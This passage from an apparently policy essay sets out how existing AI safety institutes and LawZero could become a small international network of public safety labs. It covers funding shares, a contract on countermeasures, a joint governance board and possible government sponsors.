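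The remaining explanations are inferences. Testing bodies are quick to set up. Britain, which had no treaty to negotiate, went from its first taskforce to an institute in seven months. Testing bodies also leave each government in charge of its own staff and secrets. Most rich countries already have cybersecurity agencies that defend against attacks, so a minister might see a countermeasures lab as a duplicate or expect those agencies to resist it.

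Cost, the most obvious explanation, accounts well for the lack of public frontier labs for defence, but not for the lack of small countermeasures labs, which could start at about $30 million a year each, not much more than an institute. Reluctance to share secrets and control more likely explains why those smaller labs don't exist. If that is right, making the proposal cheaper won't get founders far. They will have to start with work that involves few secrets, and let governments get used to joint control before much depends on it.

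Araujo and colleagues report criticisms of the institutes that would also apply to the labs. Some critics think the institutes specialize too narrowly, repeat the work of standards organizations, or are too close to the companies they test. The labs would also be too close to these companies from the start, because they would need the companies' models.

### The smallest set of changes

Founders could turn the existing bodies into a modest version of Bengio's network with four changes:

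1. *Create two more independent labs.* LawZero's Berlin office could become one of them, as a separate German nonprofit with its own director and board and the right to choose different methods. The third should be in another country, perhaps built around a research group that the Alignment Project already funds.
2. *Add more paying governments.* Canada and Germany would keep funding LawZero. Two further labs at a third of $100 million a year each would cost about $67 million, so four new members could share the bill at about $17 million each.
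3. *Sign a contract on countermeasures.* It would add defences against AI that nobody has fitted with guardrails to the labs' mission, starting with repairs to hospital software. It would also set out which results the labs share, how fast, and what they keep from outsiders.
4. *Set up a joint board.* It would have members from governments, universities and civil society, and would choose the auditors. The AI safety institutes could test the labs' systems for it, but they shouldn't run it, because each takes orders from its own government.

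The last two changes will probably be harder than the first two because they require giving up control rather than spending money. Canada and Germany would have to accept that a board they don't control could stop work they had paid for. LawZero would have to let labs it helped create criticize its main project and possibly compete with it for staff.

With all four changes, the result would pass seven of the eight tests, failing only the one for large compute of its own. Passing that test for three labs would cost more than $20 billion a year by the estimates for 2028, hundreds of times as much as the four changes combined, and could speed up the race in AI capabilities. The founders should therefore leave it out. LawZero's computing centre, together with a small share of a gigafactory and rented access to companies' models, would be enough for the early work.

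The network has some possible sponsors. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers pool money for safety research institutions and share testing facilities. They report that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Such an agency would be a regulator, so its supporters haven't agreed to defensive labs. But the same governments will meet at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, which gives founders about six months to draft the contract and find the first two new members.
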